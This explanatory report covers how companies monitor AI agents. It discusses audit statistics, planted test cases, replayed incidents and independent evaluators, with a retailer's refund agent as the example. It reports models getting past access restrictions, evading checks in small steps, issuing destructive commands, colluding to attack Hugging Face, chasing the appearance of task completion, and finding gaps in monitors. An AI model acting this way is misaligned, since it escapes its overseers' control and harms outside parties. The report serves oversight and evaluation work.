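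Press articles often support claims about alert fatigue with survey figures. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts in security operations centres are overwhelmed by alerts and that 71% experience burnout. The figure matches Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), an online survey of 468 US security analysts that began in December 2021, before companies used today's AI agents. Tines sells software that automates security work. The 71% combines the 47.6% who felt very burned out and the 23.7% who felt somewhat so. Only 7.3% named too many alerts as their biggest challenge, about half the share who named a lack of staff, although 37% found high false positive rates frustrating. A later Tines survey of 900 people, reported by Security Magazine, put burnout at 63%. These surveys show that many analysts are under strain, but not that false alarms are the main cause.

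Reviewers can also trust the monitor too much because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly. A supervisor who sees "low risk" next to a refund may approve it without opening the photograph. The retailer could hide the score until the supervisor has recorded a decision, which would also show how often the supervisor and the monitor disagree.

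### Random audits of unflagged cases

If staff review only what the monitor flags, they never learn what it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met their payment error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when some unflagged cases also got ordinary review. The combined approach was more vulnerable to reviewers who failed to correct a flagged error, because nobody looked at that case again.

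To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, the retailer can have staff check a random sample of the refunds it cleared. Suppose the monitor flags 250 of the month's 6,000 refunds, and reviewers find that 200 of those are wrong. Staff then check 200 of the remaining 5,750 and find four wrong, or 2%. That suggests about 115 missed errors and a detection rate of 200 / 315, or 63%. The 95% confidence interval for the missed errors runs from about 30 to 290, which puts the detection rate between about 41% and 86%. Checking more refunds would narrow the range.

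The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious-looking refunds would overstate the misses, and checking only easy ones would understate them. The retailer can check large refunds more often if it adjusts for this in the calculation. It should also mix the sample into the ordinary review queue without labels, so reviewers can't assume a refund is fine because the monitor cleared it, or wrong because it reached them.

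Random audits reveal little about very rare harm. The monitor in the opening example clears roughly 990,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. If staff check 300 cleared actions at random and find no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the cleared actions are harmful. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, they would have to check more than 250,000.

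## How monitors are tested and what deployment has shown

Random audits seldom turn up very rare harm, so a company can learn more about its monitor by planting harmful cases and counting how many the monitor flags. This test doesn't cover agents whose actions never reach the monitor, or what people do after an alarm, so the company needs other evidence before it relies on the monitor.

### What a company has to show

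monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe how outside evaluators could check the monitors that AI developers use on their own agents. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, the testing organisation mentioned earlier. The scheme has six claims about a developer's monitoring, which evaluators would test from inside the company. The first three are that monitors cover every setting in which the company's agents run, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The scheme leaves out sandboxes and other ways to contain an agent. It concentrates on whether somebody would notice an agent undermining its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident properly.

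The retailer could test coverage by comparing the number of model calls on its supplier's monthly bill with the number in the monitor's log. If the bill lists 130,000 calls and the log holds 120,000, 10,000 calls, or nearly 8%, never reached the monitor. Perhaps the marketing team set up a second agent and nobody connected it to the monitor. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to oversee AI systems, points out that such gaps are less likely when the monitor is part of the model's API, the connection through which programs call the model, than when engineers have to add it to each scaffold.

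In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the researchers estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful. A monitor that caught 90% of the bad actions in the covered traffic would catch only 68% to 85% of them overall, assuming bad actions were equally common in the uncovered traffic. The researchers also found vulnerabilities that could have let agents take some actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

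To trust a monitor, a company needs evidence that the agent can't alter it and that it doesn't share the agent's faults. The second condition is hard to meet because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's account of its own system, a co-author defended relying mainly on the most powerful models. They added that OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, and agreed that the company has to watch for collusion. Different models' errors overlap, so each added monitor catches fewer new failures than it would if the errors were independent. Running all the monitors on the same known cases would measure that overlap.

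A monitor can also stop working. The retailer could plant one obvious violation every morning, such as a $900 refund without approval, and treat a missing alarm as a fault in the monitor.

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which a monitor reviews transcripts and flags suspicious activity, then a person judges whether it is concerning and decides how to respond. Each stage can miss cases, and the misses compound. If the retailer's monitor covers 90% of refunds and flags 90% of the wrong ones among them, and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the retailer stops about 65% of wrong refunds. Delay matters too. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The refund agent would decide about 17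 cases in that time.

### Planted cases

Unlike the sentinel cases described earlier, which test the agent, a planted case tests the monitor, so it has to contain a decision the retailer already knows is wrong. The simplest method is to write a finished case, such as a refund for a coat whose photograph shows worn fabric, and insert it into the monitor's input without sending any payment.

The monitor might detect that a person wrote such a case, so having a copy of the agent make the mistake in a test system is more realistic. Apollo Research recommends tasks where the tester can be certain whether the failure happened. Tests for sabotage often do this by giving the agent a main task and a separate side task. For the refund agent, the side task might be to refund the shipping on a certain order without the required approval, which a program can confirm from the test ledger. Judgements about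 evidence are harder to label, so staff could tear one coat and wear out another before photographing them, to be sure of the right answer.

Suppose the monitor flags all 300 planted cases. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^300. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

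So even with no misses in the test, the monitor could be missing nearly 1% of such cases in real use. If a test has n cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. The limit is higher if there are a few misses.

| Planted cases | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

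A monitor that misses 1% of 300 wrong refunds a month would let three through, which the retailer can afford. The retailer might not accept the same miss rate for an agent that could delete the customer database.

These limits hold only if the planted cases resemble the errors that occur in use. If staff wrote 30 different cases and made ten copies of each with new names and dates, the monitor may treat all ten copies alike. The test would then provide little more information than 30 cases, and the limit would be close to 9.5%. A large test can also include too few cases of one kind of error. If only ten of the 300 cases involve gift cards, the monitor could flag all ten and still miss 26% of gift card errors in use. If engineers adjust the monitor's instructions until it flags every case, the result is no longer a fair estimate of how many errors it will miss, and the retailer needs new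 cases.

Planted cases can't include errors that nobody has imagined. The agent may also behave differently in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The researchers had expected models to behave better in tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. A planted-case test may therefore be more reliable for choosing between two versions of an agent than for predicting how often either will go wrong. Monitors could also perform differently in tests than in production, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't cover them.

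### Replayed incidents

A company can test a new monitor by rerunning real bad cases with it in place, instead of inventing cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial, and all its findings come from the company itself. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that the company's tests had not revealed.

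In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's guidelines told participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions through steps that could each look acceptable alone. It stated in its reasoning that it was evading a check, so a monitor that read the whole sequence would have had strong evidence.

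OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, can pause a session and alerts the user. The user then decides whether the alarm is false and the work can continue. The user knows the task but also wants it finished, and users of Claude Code approved nearly every request they received.

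To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This evidence is limited. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. It had built the safeguards in response to these failures, so the replay shows only that they work on problems it already knew about. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, partly because the company can't reconstruct the environment perfectly.

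The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did nothing, so a low rating may be fair for the result, but the monitor played no part in preventing damage. The retailer should record both what a missed action did and what it could have done.

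Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that by October, OpenAI was testing its monitors on simulated as well as recorded incidents, including attempts to evade or disable the monitors. Simulated incidents help keep the test cases unfamiliar to a monitor's builders only if other people write them. The retailer could get some of the same benefit by reserving a third of its known wrong refunds for the final test.

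### What a clean record is worth

OpenAI has also published figures from the monitor on its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company ran it for five months on tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. Security and safety teams reviewed these conversations. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor checked actions after the agent took them, though OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

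If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one trajectory in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. That makes the review load manageable, but a low alert rate can result from a well-behaved agent or from a monitor that misses misbehavior.

The lack of top-level alarms is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a serious incident happens once every ten months on average. A monitor that detects 90% of such incidents would go five months without an alarm about 64% of the time, while one that detects none would always do so. Five months without an alarm is therefore slightly better evidence that a monitor detects nothing than that it detects 90% of incidents, unless other tests have already shown that it works.

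OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that they had not. This comparison could help because the employees' reports don't depend on the monitor, but how much it shows depends on the number of reports. Twenty reports without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of 14%. Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison is least informative about subtle failures.

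Google DeepMind has taken a broader approach. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that the company wrote a roadmap for policing the agents in its own research organisation and published it to help other laboratories. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that the plan starts with ordinary security measures and training models to be safe, then adds oversight that treats the company's own agents as potentially misaligned. The oversight should still work if the training has failed unnoticed. The argument for such oversight also applies to the refund agent, which can make costly mistakes without bad intentions.

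According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on one million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events were not malicious and came from agents that misread a request or pursued it too eagerly. DeepMind says the system also runs live on its Gemini Spark agent, where it can catch problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen. OpenAI's researchers similarly describe the main problem in their coding agents as an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. Both companies are reporting what their own monitors flagged, so the pattern may partly reflect what those monitors are good at finding. Measuring how often the monitors miss something would require planting test cases or auditing tasks they cleared.

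### What went unnoticed in 2026

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The refund agent would decide about 1,400 cases in that time.

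According to METR's own August report, about 1,200 of the agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Since so much activity was recorded, monitoring probably fell short because nobody examined the records in time.

Also on 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model and said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. That statement doesn't necessarily conflict with the attack, because it concerned the internal use of one model and the attack came from an evaluation. But a reader who took it as evidence about all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled, which is why the coverage claim has to come first.

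Investigating afterwards was also difficult. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit carried out the outside inquiry. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, concludes that tools for inspecting agents' records need evaluation themselves. The retailer could test any such tool on a log with known faults before trusting its report on a real one.

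On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. METR is also investigating those incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring when METR and Redwood began their test on 21 July, and that the test assessed the system as it stood then. The coverage estimate of 75% to 94% therefore describes the period around the attack and is probably too low for later months.

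The incidents also changed the debate about when outsiders should test a model. Evaluators had usually received the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also can't reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

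### Who should do the monitoring

A developer has the best access to its own model. It can read the full reasoning, probe the activations and change the model when a monitor finds a fault, and its staff know the system better than any outsider. Confidentiality is another reason to keep the work in-house. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. During the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied and gave them devices that never left the premises.

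The objection is that a developer loses time and money when its monitor finds something serious. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model shows that a company will sometimes accept that loss. But OpenAI is the public's only source on the pause and on how the new safeguards performed.

The business that uses an agent knows things its supplier can't learn from the model's activations. The retailer, for example, can know that a coat came back undamaged, or that a supervisor promised a customer free shipping. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. When a monitor flags a decision, judging whether it was defensible or discriminatory takes knowledge of banking. This is a good argument for having the retailer judge refunds.

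Businesses have weaknesses as monitors too. Srikumar and Nguyen write that engineering budgets, not risk, currently determine what companies monitor. To connect records spread across several companies, they propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start. The retailer could then combine its supplier's records with its own without writing special software for each supplier.

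An independent evaluator has less reason to overlook a fault, provided the company it evaluates can't reward it for doing so. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for such evaluations. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should control what it publishes and disclose its methods, its access and the terms of its work. The letter also recommends that companies use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

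Anthropic's first choice doesn't obviously meet these conditions. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and will fund its work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may do careful work, but a critical report could put a valuable relationship at risk. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid that problem.

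The work should be divided according to what each party can know. The retailer is best placed to run the monitor on its refunds because it has the ledger, the policy and the complaints. The supplier should monitor the model's reasoning and activations, which the retailer may never receive. An outside firm should test both monitors by planting cases that the people running them don't know about. Its fee shouldn't depend on the results. The firm would need far less access for this than to run a monitor itself, so confidentiality is less of a concern.

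### Voluntary access and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to the evaluators' findings.

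OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

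Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

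These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, so readers couldn't tell whether an important finding was missing.

Critics say the November agreements still fall short of the promise. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't have employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. The critics are right that the agreements fall short, but a limited assessment is still more useful than the company's word alone if its limits are published.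 If a report lists the agents that evaluators couldn't examine, readers can treat coverage of those agents as unproven.

No law requires this access. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but the court has not yet ruled on that claim.

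California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't apply to a retailer that only uses an agent. The EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, but an amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the rules probably won't cover a refund agent even then.

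The retailer is still responsible under ordinary consumer and contract law for what its agent does. Air Canada had to pay damages for its chatbot's mistaken promise, even though no special AI law applied. A retailer would probably still have to honour a refund its agent had promised, even if the supplier had given assurances that it monitors its models or an evaluator had reported favourably on that supplier.
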